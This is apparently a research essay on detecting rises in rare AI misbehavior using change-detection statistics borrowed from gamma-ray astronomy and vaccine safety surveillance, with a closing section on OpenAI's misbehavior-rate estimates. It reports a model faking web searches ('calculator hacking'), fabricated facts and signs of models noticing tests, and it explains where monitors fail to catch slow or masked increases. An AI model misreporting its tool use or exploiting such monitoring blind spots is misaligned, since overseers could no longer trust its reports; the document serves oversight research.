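| 7 | 0 | 9 / 7 | 0.26 | 5 / 4 | discarded |

On day 7 the ratio since day 4 is 1.25, below the 1.29 since day 1, so the algorithm discards the later curve. This is safe because the later curve is higher than the earlier one only for increases above about 1.73-fold. That boundary stays fixed because each new count adds the same amount to both curves. By day 7, the data since day 4 fit the baseline better than any increase that large. If such an increase follows, a start on day 8 will fit it better than a start on day 4.

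Ward and colleagues prove that after n counts the algorithm stores between ln(n)/2 and (ln(n) + 1)/2 curves on average. That is about seven curves after a million counts, compared with about 20 windows for a method that doubles the window length each time. Dilillo and colleagues tested a version that uses a later shortcut to skip most of the peak calculations. On an ordinary laptop processor, it processed just over a million counts in about 20 milliseconds, half the time their imitation of Fermi's method took. After a year of updating 1,000 detectors every minute, an operator would have about 7,000 curves to update each minute, compared with half a billion run lengths for the unpruned Bayesian method.

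### Tests on simulated and real bursts

Dilillo and colleagues simulated 30,000 light curves modeled on one short burst and 30,000 modeled on one long burst, at 30 levels of brightness. All the algorithms used the astronomers' five-sigma threshold, which corresponds to h = 12.5. The exhaustive search tested every window using the true background, which the last three algorithms in the table had to estimate.

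| Algorithm | Short bursts found | False alarms, short set | Long bursts found | False alarms, long set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 19,024 | 26 | 25,001 | 351 |
| Poisson-FOCuS, known background | 18,877 | 16 | 25,072 | 230 |
| Poisson-FOCuS, estimated background | 18,913 | 23 | 21,626 | 368 |
| Imitation of Fermi's method | 16,400 | 9 | 18,668 | 89 |
| Imitation of BATSE's method | 14,100 | 4 | 13,360 | 18 |

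With an estimated background, Poisson-FOCuS found about 15% more bursts than the imitation of Fermi's method in both sets. It also raised more false alarms, because it tests more windows at the same threshold. At equal false-alarm rates, its advantage would be smaller. Estimating the background made it miss about 3,400 long bursts, because photons from a long, faint burst are included in the background estimate, which hides the burst.

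The researchers also ran the algorithm on three separate weeks of Fermi data. It found all 19 gamma-ray bursts that Fermi's own software had detected, plus three events that the software had missed and that match a catalog of likely short bursts. In the week with high solar activity, it also flagged 16 events that appear in neither catalog. These were real flashes, visible in several detectors, but Dilillo and colleagues think that most came from the Sun, which shows that a search for increases of any size will also find increases unrelated to its target.

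Ward and colleagues expected Poisson-FOCuS to fly on HERMES. Six HERMES satellites reached orbit in March 2025, and Baroni reports that a burst detection algorithm runs on board in real time. We found no public confirmation that this algorithm is Poisson-FOCuS. Other missions still use preset timescales. The French-Chinese satellite SVOM searches timescales from 10 milliseconds to 20 minutes, according to *ECLAIRs* (2026). *Predictions for Short Gamma-Ray Burst Detections by COSI* (2026) describes a planned telescope that will run 16 versions of a Fermi-style test at once. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) provides the FOCuS method as free software for R and Python.

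### A CUSUM designed for the wrong increase

An operator of an AI model also doesn't know in advance how large an increase will be. The CUSUM designed for a doubling climbs steadily only if the event rate exceeds 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) times baseline, so after a 30% increase it reaches the threshold only when events cluster by chance.

According to *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023), the detection delay then grows in proportion to the threshold if the change is large enough for the statistic to climb, with the square of the threshold if the change is exactly at that boundary, and exponentially with the threshold if the change is smaller. We calculated the effect for a million screened outputs and one expected baseline event a day.

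| ARL | Doubling, CUSUM designed for a doubling | 30% rise, CUSUM designed for a doubling | 30% rise, CUSUM designed for a 30% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.8 days | 58 days | 47 days |
| 10 years | 15.6 days | 168 days | 97 days |
| 10,000 years | 33.5 days | 5.3 years | 264 days |

In the last row, an operator monitors 1,000 behaviors and accepts one false alarm in ten years across all of them. Keeping false alarms that rare requires such a high threshold for each detector that a 30% increase goes unnoticed for more than five years. With a single detector and one false alarm a year, designing for the wrong size of increase adds only 11 days to the detection delay.

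### What searching over all sizes costs

A simple remedy is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different increase. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) notes that this is asymptotically optimal if the true increase is one of a finite list. If an operator runs three CUSUMs, designed for a 30% rise, a doubling and a tenfold rise, and sets each to give one false alarm in 30 years, together they give about one in ten years. At a million outputs a day, we calculate that they flag a 30% rise within 123 days on average, a doubling within 18.5 days and a tenfold rise within 18 hours. A single CUSUM designed for a doubling, with the same overall false-alarm rate, takes 168 days, 15.6 days and 28 hours respectively.

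Searching every size without gaps is harder with rare events than with photons. If the operator records exact event times and a starting time falls just before an event, one event has been observed when almost none were expected. The curve for that starting time has an almost infinite peak, so any single event would set off the alarm. Astronomers avoid this by grouping photons into short time bins. An operator can use daily counts or put an upper limit on μ.

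We use the standard approximation for high thresholds to estimate the effect of the full search, limited to increases of up to tenfold. At a million outputs a day and one false alarm a year, the threshold rises from 4.5 to about 7.4, and the average delay in flagging a doubling rises from 9.8 days to about 16. The large increases account for most of the rise in the threshold. A CUSUM for a tenfold increase alone needs a threshold of 7.1, because a few events close together can raise its statistic a lot. Using a separate threshold for each size, as in the set of three, would avoid applying the higher threshold to small increases.

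The trade-off favors the search much more at high traffic. At a billion outputs a day and one false alarm a year, the search flags a doubling in about 49 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for the CUSUM designed for a doubling. It flags a 30% rise in about 8 hours, while that CUSUM takes 22.

### Rates that rise gradually

All the methods so far assume that the rate jumps. But misbehavior might also spread slowly, for example as users share a prompt that works or as a company moves customers to a new model in stages. Suppose the rate climbs in a straight line from baseline to double over T days, with m expected baseline events a day. After s days it exceeds the baseline by a fraction s/T. A small increase x produces about x²/2 units of evidence per expected baseline event, so day s contributes about m s²/(2T²). Adding up the contributions over t days gives

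accumulated evidence ≈ m t³ / (6T²)

The alarm comes when this reaches the threshold h, so

detection time ≈ (6hT²/m)^(1/3)

This formula is our own approximation. It uses the average evidence, ignores random variation, and assumes that the shape of the increase is known in advance. The table gives the result for a rate that takes a year to double.

| Outputs screened per day | Baseline events per day | Detection time, h = 7 | Detection time, h = 12 |
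|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 178 days | 212 days |
| 10 million | 10 | 82 days | 99 days |
| 100 million | 100 | 38 days | 46 days |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 18 days | 21 days |

A threshold near 7 suits the smallest of these services, and 12 or somewhat more suits the largest. Detection therefore takes about half a year at one baseline event a day and about three weeks at a thousand a day. The exact threshold matters little because detection time grows only with its cube root.

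The cube root also limits the benefit of more traffic. A thousand times as many outputs shortens the detection time for a gradual increase only about eightfold, but cuts it from ten days to 40 minutes for a sudden doubling. The early days of a gradual increase provide almost no evidence at any volume. At a million outputs a day, the rate is 49% above baseline when the alarm comes, and about 43 extra events have occurred. At a billion a day, the rate is only 6% above baseline, but about 620 extra events have occurred, compared with about 27 before a sudden doubling is flagged.

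An alarm is also hard to interpret at the lowest volume, because a detector that averages one false alarm a year has a 39% chance of raising one within 178 days even if the rate never changes.

A detector can catch a gradual increase without modeling it as gradual. Poisson-FOCuS fits a constant increase to the most recent part of the climb. We calculate that the best fit covers the last two-thirds of the time since the climb began and captures eight-ninths of the evidence, and that missing the rest lengthens the detection time by only 4%. But the estimated change point is too late. If the climb begins on day 0 and the alarm comes on day 24, the algorithm will date the change to about day 8, so an operator looking for the cause should also examine earlier releases.

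The CUSUM designed for a doubling does worse, because the rate doesn't pass 1.44 times baseline until day 162. At a billion outputs a day, it has many opportunities to reach the threshold by chance before then, and we estimate that it does so after about six weeks on average. A search over all sizes with the same false-alarm rate detects the increase after about three and a half weeks.

### Where bursts and model behavior differ

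A satellite that hasn't detected a gamma-ray burst by the time it ends has usually lost the chance to alert other telescopes, so covering every timescale is especially important in astronomy. A lasting shift in a model's behavior keeps producing evidence, so a detector designed for the wrong size may still find it, though the shift does harm in the meantime. Some misbehavior is short-lived, like a burst. For example, a jailbreak may spread for a few hours until the company blocks it.

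Satellite software also ignores small, long increases, because bursts very rarely last for hours and a lagging estimate makes a rising background look exactly like a faint, long increase. Ward and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on μ. With a limit of 1.1, the software discards any starting time if the excess since then is below 4.9%. An AI operator using this limit would discard the evidence that first reveals the slow climb at a billion outputs a day, where the average excess is about 4.3%.

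The satellites' way of estimating the background is unsuitable for the same reason. Fermi averages the counts over about 17 seconds and leaves out the latest four, so an increase that lasted half a minute would become the new background. An operator who kept re-estimating the baseline from recent traffic would also absorb a lasting shift into it, though more slowly.

Astronomers can also check an alarm against a second detector. Fermi has 12 detectors of the type used in these tests, and its software requires at least two of them to exceed the threshold at the same time. Each collects its own photons from the same burst, whereas an AI operator who split the outputs between two detectors would give each only half of the events. At a million outputs a day, each would then take nearly twice as long to gather the same evidence.

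## Vaccine and hospital surveillance: uncertain baselines and changing populations

Much of the work in medical monitoring goes into calculating how many cases to expect. A gamma-ray satellite measures its background many times a minute, but medical monitors often have to use records several years old to predict the rate of a harm that affects a few people in 100,000, in a population whose age and health keep changing.

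### Birth defects and surgical deaths

Rina Chen proposed the sets method in 1978 for monitoring birth defects. A registry counts the births between one affected baby and the next, and raises an alarm when a chosen number of consecutive gaps are all shorter than a limit. Because the registry measures each gap by the number of births instead of days, a baby boom doesn't cause a false alarm.

We applied the sets method to the one-in-a-million behavior, with an ARL of 365 expected baseline events. An alarm that requires five short gaps in a row takes about 20 expected baseline events to detect a doubling of the rate. The best setting requires about twelve in a row, each shorter than 1.11 expected baseline events, and takes 13.7. CUSUM takes 9.8. The sets method is slower because one long gap cancels all the short ones before it, and because a gap just under the limit counts as much as a tiny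 one.

Chen's method treats every birth as equally risky. Surgery needs a different approach, because a hospital that accepts the sickest patients will have more deaths even if its surgeons are excellent. In 2000 Stefan Steiner and colleagues introduced the risk-adjusted CUSUM, which starts from each patient's predicted risk of death, p. To test for a doubling of the odds of death, the chart adds

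ln(2/(1 + p)) if the patient dies

−ln(1 + p) if the patient survives

and resets to zero as usual. The death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.68, while the death of one with a 30% risk adds only 0.43. Survival subtracts 0.01 and 0.26 respectively.

When p is tiny, the two scores are almost exactly 0.693 and −p. The chart then becomes the Poisson CUSUM, with the sum of the individual risks as the expected count. For a one-in-a-million behavior, adjusting for case mix therefore changes only the expected number of baseline events.

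*CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to hip implants in the Netherlands, which may fail years after the operation. Each patient adds to the expected number of failures for as long as the implant is under observation, at a rate that depends on the patient's characteristics and the time since surgery. The chart tests for a higher failure rate among all patients treated after some point and estimates the size of the increase from the data. An operator could monitor long agent sessions the same way, adding to the expected count for every hour a session runs and testing for a change among sessions that started after a model update.

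### A vaccine signal from its first cases to follow-up

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organizations, covers about nine million people a year. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that its researchers first used Wald's sequential test, which requires them to specify the size of the increase in risk to test for. For one new childhood vaccine, testing for a 20% increase and testing for a doubling led to opposite conclusions. Davis explains that this can happen when the true increase is 20%, because the data then fit the hypothesis of no increase better than that of a doubling.

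The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved the problem with the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which uses the increase that best fits the data. MaxSPRT calculates the same statistic as Poisson-FOCuS, a ln(a/b) − (a − b) for a cases found and b expected, but with only one starting time, the start of vaccination. Its threshold is chosen to limit the chance of any false alarm during a planned period of surveillance, often to 5%, rather than to set an ARL.

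Weintraub (2013), in *Rotavirus Vaccines and Intussusception in the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*, reports a signal for the rotavirus vaccine RV1. Six health care organizations watched for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and can block it, during the week after each dose. Between April 2008 and March 2013, infants received 207,955 doses. Rates from 2001 to 2005 predicted 0.716 cases, and six occurred. The statistic was therefore

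6 ln(6/0.716) − (6 − 0.716) = 7.47

compared with a threshold of 2.565. The rules also required at least three cases. We calculate that the third case was enough if it came within roughly the first 165,000 doses, and that the fourth was enough whenever it came.

The researchers adjusted the expected count for each infant's age in weeks and health care organization. Second doses, which infants receive when they are older, had 2.7 times as many expected cases per dose as first doses, so a single average rate would have given the wrong expected count whenever the proportion of second doses changed.

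Rates from earlier years can mislead even after adjustment, so the follow-up compared these infants with others who received a different rotavirus vaccine, RV5, during the same years. Reviewers also read the medical charts and confirmed six of the seven RV1 cases they examined. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* (2014) estimates that the risk after RV1 was 9.4 times the risk after RV5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 103.8. The excess was about 5 cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants. So few cases were enough to reach the threshold only because the increase was so large. If the risk had doubled instead, we calculate that the statistic would have needed about 6.6 expected cases to reach the threshold, which would have taken more than nine times as many doses.

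*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein et al., 2010) describes weekly monitoring, begun in 2007, of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The monitoring produced a signal for seizures based on about 43,000 doses given between February 2006 and August 2007. An early follow-up that the CDC published in 2008 found nine febrile seizures per 10,000 children after the combined vaccine, roughly double the four per 10,000 after separate injections. At the lower rate, about 17 febrile seizures would be expected after 43,000 doses, which is within the range of 7 to 18 expected baseline events that a CUSUM needs to detect a doubling at ARLs from 100 to 10,000.

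In February 2008, two years after the first of these doses, the researchers reported their findings to the federal vaccine advisory committee, which withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine. Klein and colleagues then analyzed twice as many doses. They estimated that the risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 times as high with the combined vaccine as with separate vaccines, or one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses.

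Rarer harms take longer to detect. In the simulations of a pandemic flu vaccine in *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a signal for febrile seizures usually appeared after two months and one for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after six. In 10% of runs, the simulated system never detected the Guillain-Barré signal.

MaxSPRT suits a newly released model, because any change caused by the release starts on a known date. It is a poor choice for detecting later changes. Suppose an operator screens a million outputs a day, finds exactly the expected 365 events in the first year, and then the rate doubles. We calculate that MaxSPRT would take about 47 days to reach even the low threshold from the rotavirus study, because its statistic includes the whole year before the change. CUSUM, with one false alarm a year, would take about ten days.

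Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, report that nine of the Datalink's ten early signals were false. The signals came from three years of monitoring five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. If every test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone would produce fewer than two on average. The other causes Yih and colleagues identified include imprecise background rates, changes in incidence or medical coding over time, and unsuitable comparison groups. Raising the threshold is an inefficient remedy for such errors, because a wrong baseline keeps adding false evidence for as long as monitoring continues.

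Signals therefore need follow-up, but published studies often do not report any. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 review of 18 vaccine studies that used this kind of rapid monitoring, found that two-thirds reported no further evaluation of their signals.

### Traffic that grows and changes its mix

As traffic grows, an operator has to calculate the expected count per output and raise the threshold to keep the same calendar ARL. To maintain a rate of one false alarm a year, the CUSUM threshold has to rise by about 0.69 each time the screened volume doubles. Each increase adds 1.8 expected baseline events to the delay in detecting a doubled rate, though the delay in days still falls.

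Yajun Mei, Sung Won Han and Kwok-Leung Tsui proved in *Early Detection of a Change in Poisson Rate after Accounting for Population Size Effects* (2011) that a generalized likelihood ratio method is optimal for this problem in the limit of rare false alarms. But in their simulations, it was sometimes less efficient than simpler methods that weighted the evidence by population size or adjusted the threshold to it. An operator with fast-growing traffic should therefore simulate the expected growth before choosing a detector.

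A detector that ignores weekly cycles can give false alarms most of the time. Laub and colleagues ran a CUSUM on the insurer's calls, assuming the same expected number in every half hour. They had set the threshold for about one false alarm a year, but the statistic was above it for about 80% of the test period because nearly every weekday was busier than the long-run average. They then predicted each half hour's calls from the day of the week, the month, the long-term trend and whether the previous day was a holiday. With these predictions, the statistic stayed low most of the time, although some alarms came just as a brief surge was ending.

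Counting expected events per output corrects for cycles in volume but not for cycles in what people ask for. Suppose 80% of a service's outputs are for work tasks, where the behavior appears 0.5 times per million outputs, and 20% are for personal conversations, where it appears three times per million. The average is one per million. If the share of personal conversations rises to 40%, the average rises to 1.5 per million even though the model's rate for each type of output is unchanged. At a million outputs a day, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the rate would raise an alarm after about 27 days.

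As in vaccine surveillance, the operator can correct the expected count by multiplying the number of outputs in each category by that category's baseline rate and adding the results. This gives 1.5 expected events a day after the shift, so the CUSUM has no excess to detect. The categories might be based on task type, language, country, and whether the request comes from an app or a developer's program. When there are too many categories to estimate each rate separately, a regression model can predict the risk of each output, as such models do for patients in hospital charts.

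Adjustment can't correct for a characteristic that nobody records. It can also hide a real problem if the change affects the characteristic being adjusted for. For example, if a model update steers users into long personal conversations, adjusting for conversation type would hide part of the harm the update caused. An operator should therefore adjust for what users bring to the model and also watch the unadjusted rate. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 vaccine monitoring systems and found that only 75% of studies addressed such confounding, mostly by adjusting the expected rate.

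### What an estimated baseline costs

An operator has to estimate the baseline rate from past events, and an estimate from 100 events has a standard error of 10%. The next table gives our calculations of how such errors affect a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the rate. The middle columns are for one expected baseline event a day and a planned ARL of one year, and the last column is for 100 events a day and ten years.

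| True baseline compared with the assumed one | ARL, planned as one year | Delay in detecting a doubling | ARL, planned as ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 6.8 years | 21 days | 3,000 years |
| 10% lower | 2.4 years | 13.5 days | 150 years |
| Equal | 1 year | 9.8 days | 10 years |
| 10% higher | 175 days | 7.7 days | 11 months |
| 20% higher | 95 days | 6.3 days | 46 days |

About one in six baseline estimates made from 100 events is low enough to put the operator in the fourth row or worse. Underestimating the baseline shortens the ARL more at high volume because a long ARL requires a high threshold h. The ARL grows in proportion to e^h when the baseline is correct, but only as e^(0.75h) when the true rate is 10% higher than assumed. At 100 events a day, the threshold is 11.4, and the smaller exponent shortens the ARL more than tenfold.

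Murat Caner Testik found the same sensitivity in Poisson CUSUM charts in 2007, and a 2006 review by Willis Jensen and colleagues concluded that control charts with estimated baselines need far more past data than users commonly assume.

Busy services can collect those data. A service with 100 events a day accumulates 10,000 past events in 100 days, which reduces the standard error to 1%. An error of that size shortens a ten-year ARL only to about 7.8 years. At one event a day, collecting 10,000 events would take 27 years.

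A smaller service can instead assume a baseline 10% above its estimate. If the estimate is right, we calculate that this lengthens the delay in detecting a doubling from 9.8 days to about 12 and makes false alarms rarer than planned.

Another option is to include the uncertainty in the test, as the conditional version of MaxSPRT does by treating the past count as random too. Suppose an operator finds 20 events where the past rate predicts 10. If the baseline is known exactly, the log-likelihood ratio is 3.9. We calculate that it falls to 3.4 if the baseline comes from 100 past events and to 2.4 if it comes from 20. The operator then needs more new events to reach the same level of evidence, but a baseline that was estimated too low by chance is less likely to cause a false alarm.

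### Fixed and rolling baselines

Collecting more past data means going further back, to a time when the rate may have been different. In *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024), Hu, Shoaibi and colleagues report that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitoring signaled an increase in seizures among children aged 2 to 5 after two COVID-19 vaccines, based on 72 cases. The expected count came from 2020, when seizures were unusually rare. By 2022, the background rate was 2.2 to 2.4 times as high, so even a vaccine with no effect could have appeared to double the risk.

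When Hu and colleagues repeated the tests with 2022 rates, the signal disappeared. With 2019 rates, it remained for one of the vaccines in two of three databases. Changing the baseline year could therefore change the result, but it couldn't show whether the vaccine caused seizures. The FDA advised caution about the finding because such rapid monitoring adjusts for few other influences, and said that any signal would need a better-controlled follow-up study.

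Averaging over, say, the latest 30 days keeps the baseline current, but a lasting increase soon becomes part of the baseline, as it does with the satellites' background estimates. If the rate suddenly doubles from one expected event a day to two, we calculate that the statistic of a CUSUM designed for a doubling climbs for less than 12 days before it starts to drift down. In that time it gains about 2.2 units of evidence on average, less than half of the 4.54 needed for an alarm.

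A slow rise is even easier to miss. If the rate climbs steadily and doubles over a year, it is never more than about 4% above its rolling 30-day average. By the earlier formula for gradual rises, an operator with a fixed baseline and a million outputs a day would detect this increase in about six months. Ending the 30-day window 90 days earlier helps, because the rate then reaches 28% above the rolling baseline. But that percentage shrinks later in the year as the baseline rises too.

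For infectious diseases, public health agencies use a compromise that Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996. The method compares each week's count with counts from the same time of year in several previous years, which accounts for seasons without using recent weeks. It also gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't inflate the baseline. Few AI services have several years of comparable data, because their models change every few months.

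It is more practical for an AI operator to fix the baseline when a model is released and change it only after a person has reviewed the reason. The operator can also run a second detector against the original baseline, so that a series of small, individually reasonable updates can't hide a large total increase. This policy requires consistent grading, since a gradual change in the grader looks the same as a change in the model.

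Revised records cause a related problem. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, a 2026 paper on vaccine and drug monitoring, points out that most sequential tests assume that data already tested will not change. An AI operator breaks this assumption by regrading old outputs or adding results from a backlog. As a precaution, the operator can save the counts used in each test and recalculate the whole statistic after any revision.

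Comparing two groups at the same time avoids the need for a historical baseline. The rotavirus researchers did this with RV5, and an operator can do it by keeping the old model on a random half of traffic after an update. Seasons, news events and changes in the user base then affect both halves equally. Each new event has a 50% chance of coming from the new model if the update leaves the event rate unchanged, and a two-thirds chance if the update doubles it.

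This protection makes detection much slower. At a total of a million outputs a day, we calculate that the comparison yields 0.085 units of evidence a day, versus 0.386 when the new model handles all traffic and the baseline is known. The comparison is most useful at high volumes, or as a check after a faster detector raises an alarm.

### Clustered events

A single user who repeats a successful prompt can set off a false alarm, but much smaller clusters also make false alarms more frequent. Suppose the baseline still averages one event a day, but every incident produces two events at once. Each incident then raises the CUSUM statistic by 1.39 instead of 0.69, and we calculate that the ARL falls from 365 days to 57. With five events per incident, it falls to about 18 days.

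Vaccine researchers avoid this by counting patients instead of medical visits. Klein and colleagues counted only a child's first seizure in the 42 days after vaccination. They also excluded children with a seizure diagnosis in the 42 days before it, because the new record might have been a follow-up visit. An AI operator could count each account once in a given period and treat near-identical prompts from different accounts as one incident, but the baseline has to use the same definition.

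Counting incidents instead of individual events restores the planned ARL but lengthens the detection delay. With two events per incident and one false alarm a year, detecting a doubling of the rate takes about 16 days instead of 9.8. The 9.8-day delay was not achievable at that false-alarm rate, because the second event in each pair provided no new information.

The operator can't always tell which events belong together. Users may copy a prompt from a private forum and reword it, and privacy rules may prevent the operator from linking accounts. In that case, the operator can use a distribution with more variance than the Poisson, such as the negative binomial. If daily counts average one but have a variance of two, the negative binomial gives a 6.3% chance of four or more events in a day, compared with 1.9% under the Poisson. A CUSUM based on the negative binomial therefore requires more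 evidence before raising an alarm.

A rougher correction is to divide the log-likelihood ratio by the variance-to-mean ratio of the daily counts, which the operator can estimate from past data. When every incident produces two events, the variance-to-mean ratio is 2, and the correction gives the same statistic as counting incidents. The correction works less well when clusters vary greatly in size, since the past data may not include the largest ones.

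Removing clusters can also remove the signal. If an update makes the model easier to exploit repeatedly, the number of affected users may stay the same while each obtains many more harmful outputs. A detector that counts users would miss this, so an operator should also monitor the number of events per incident. Gomon and colleagues cite two hospital charts that are particularly suited to finding clustered failures quickly, while their own chart is designed to detect a general rise in the failure rate.

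## OpenAI's estimates of misbehavior rates: sampling and grading errors

In June 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its models misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Before a release, the researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove an answer, and have the new model write a replacement. Another AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replacement for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool. The share of answers it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade a sample of the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the two rates. OpenAI still uses the method, which appears in its December post *How we measure alignment* (2026).

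OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behavior with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the release. On April 20, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic simulation, but they did not look at the real rates until the next day.

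On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. But they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4 they forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 answers, down from 11.0 under GPT-5.2. The real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

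These errors are too large for an operator to use the forecasts as baselines for a change detector. If the true rate were a constant 1.5 times the forecast, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling would raise a false alarm as quickly as it did after the shift toward personal conversations in the previous section. The operator needs to measure the baseline on real traffic after the release, which takes a very large sample when the behavior is rare.

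### What a sample of 200,000 conversations can show

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 conversations contains one event on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The behavior in our example is five times rarer. The next table shows how many events each sample would contain if the grader made no mistakes.

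| Conversations graded | Expected events, before and after the doubling | Chance of no events, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 90% and 82% |
| 200,000 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 82% and 67% |
| 700,000 | 0.7 and 1.4 | 50% and 25% |
| 1.3 million | 1.3 and 2.6 | 27% and 7% |

No method can reliably detect a doubling of the rate within 200,000 conversations. An operator who raised an alarm at the first event would have an 18% chance of a false alarm if the rate had not doubled, and a 33% chance of detecting the change if it had. Requiring two events would cut the chance of a false alarm to 1.8% but miss the doubling 94% of the time.

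Continuous sampling helps, but detection is still slow. The GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks, or about 50,000 conversations a day. We calculate that if an operator kept sampling at that rate with a perfect grader, a CUSUM with one false alarm in ten years would take about 160 days to flag the doubling. In that time, users of a service with a billion outputs a day would encounter about 320,000 events.

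The same pace is fast enough for more common behaviors. Calculator hacking roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 5.5 to 17.6 events per 50,000 answers. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling, with one false alarm a year, would flag such a rise in about a day if the rate were otherwise steady. But Williams and colleagues found that a typical behavior's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI updated the models' instructions.

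Some of the published changes are based on very few flagged answers. The measured rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In a sample of about 200,000, the lower rate means about two flagged answers. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000, so the real increase could be anywhere from slight to more than thirtyfold.

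Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, developer traffic, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. A larger sample drawn the same way would still miss changes that occurred only in the excluded traffic, such as a doubling of some behavior among coding agents.

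Outside researchers have even less data. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), replaced OpenAI's private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats. One flagged answer in that sample corresponds to a rate of 1 in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of appearing at all, a behavior has to occur at a rate of about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the rate of our one-in-a-million behavior.

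For more common behaviors, the public data worked fairly well. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But for six categories involving tool use, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and involve few such tasks.

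### How false positives dilute the evidence

A bigger sample gives the operator more flags, but some of them will be mistakes. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that the grader wrongly flags. A million outputs contain one real event at baseline and about a million harmless outputs, so a grader that catches every event flags

1 + 1,000,000f outputs before the doubling

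2 + 1,000,000f outputs after it

With f = 1 in 10,000, doubling the rate of the behavior raises the number of flags from 101 to 102, an increase of only 1%.

The information rate follows from the earlier formula if we replace the baseline of 1 with the baseline number of flags, B = 1 + 1,000,000f, and the doubling with an increase by a factor of 1 + 1/B. With the earlier approximation for small increases, this gives

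information per million outputs ≈ B × (1/B)²/2 = 1/(2B)

For B = 101 this is about 0.005, compared with 0.386 for a perfect grader, so the evidence grows about 80 times more slowly. With f = 1 in 100, B is 10,001 and the evidence grows about 7,700 times more slowly.

We calculated the resulting delays for a CUSUM designed for the increase in flags, with one false alarm a year. We assumed that f is constant and that the operator knows it exactly.

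| False-positive rate | Flags per million, before and after | Delay at 1 million outputs a day | Delay at 1 billion outputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 9.8 days | 40 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 and 12 | 46 days | 4.7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 and 102 | 138 days | 32 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 10,001 and 10,002 | 323 days | 43 days |

In the last row, the detector at the smaller service is almost useless. It takes 323 days on average to raise an alarm after a doubling and 365 days if nothing has changed.

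Even with a grader that is right 99.99% of the time, only one in 101 flags is correct here. Keeping even half of the information requires a false-positive rate roughly as low as the baseline rate.

OpenAI's published rates set an upper limit on its graders' false-positive rates, because a grader can't wrongly flag more answers than it flags in total. For GPT-5.4, the flagged share ranged from about 2 in 100,000 for signs that the model believed it was being tested to 322 in 100,000 for fabricated facts. The actual false-positive rates may be much lower. But if a behavior occurred once in a million outputs, even a false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000 would produce 20 false flags for every real event.

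### Grader drift

The delays in the table are optimistic because f rarely stays constant. If f rises by 1%, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000, false flags per million rise from 100 to 101. Total flags then rise from 101 to 102, the same increase as if the rate of misbehavior had doubled. With f = 1 in 100, a 0.01% rise is enough to add one false flag per million.

More traffic makes the increase easier to detect but doesn't help identify its cause. At a billion outputs a day, daily flags rise from 101,000 to 102,000, which is about three times the normal day-to-day variation. An operator would notice this within a couple of days. But the expected number of flags each day is the same under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however long the operator waits.

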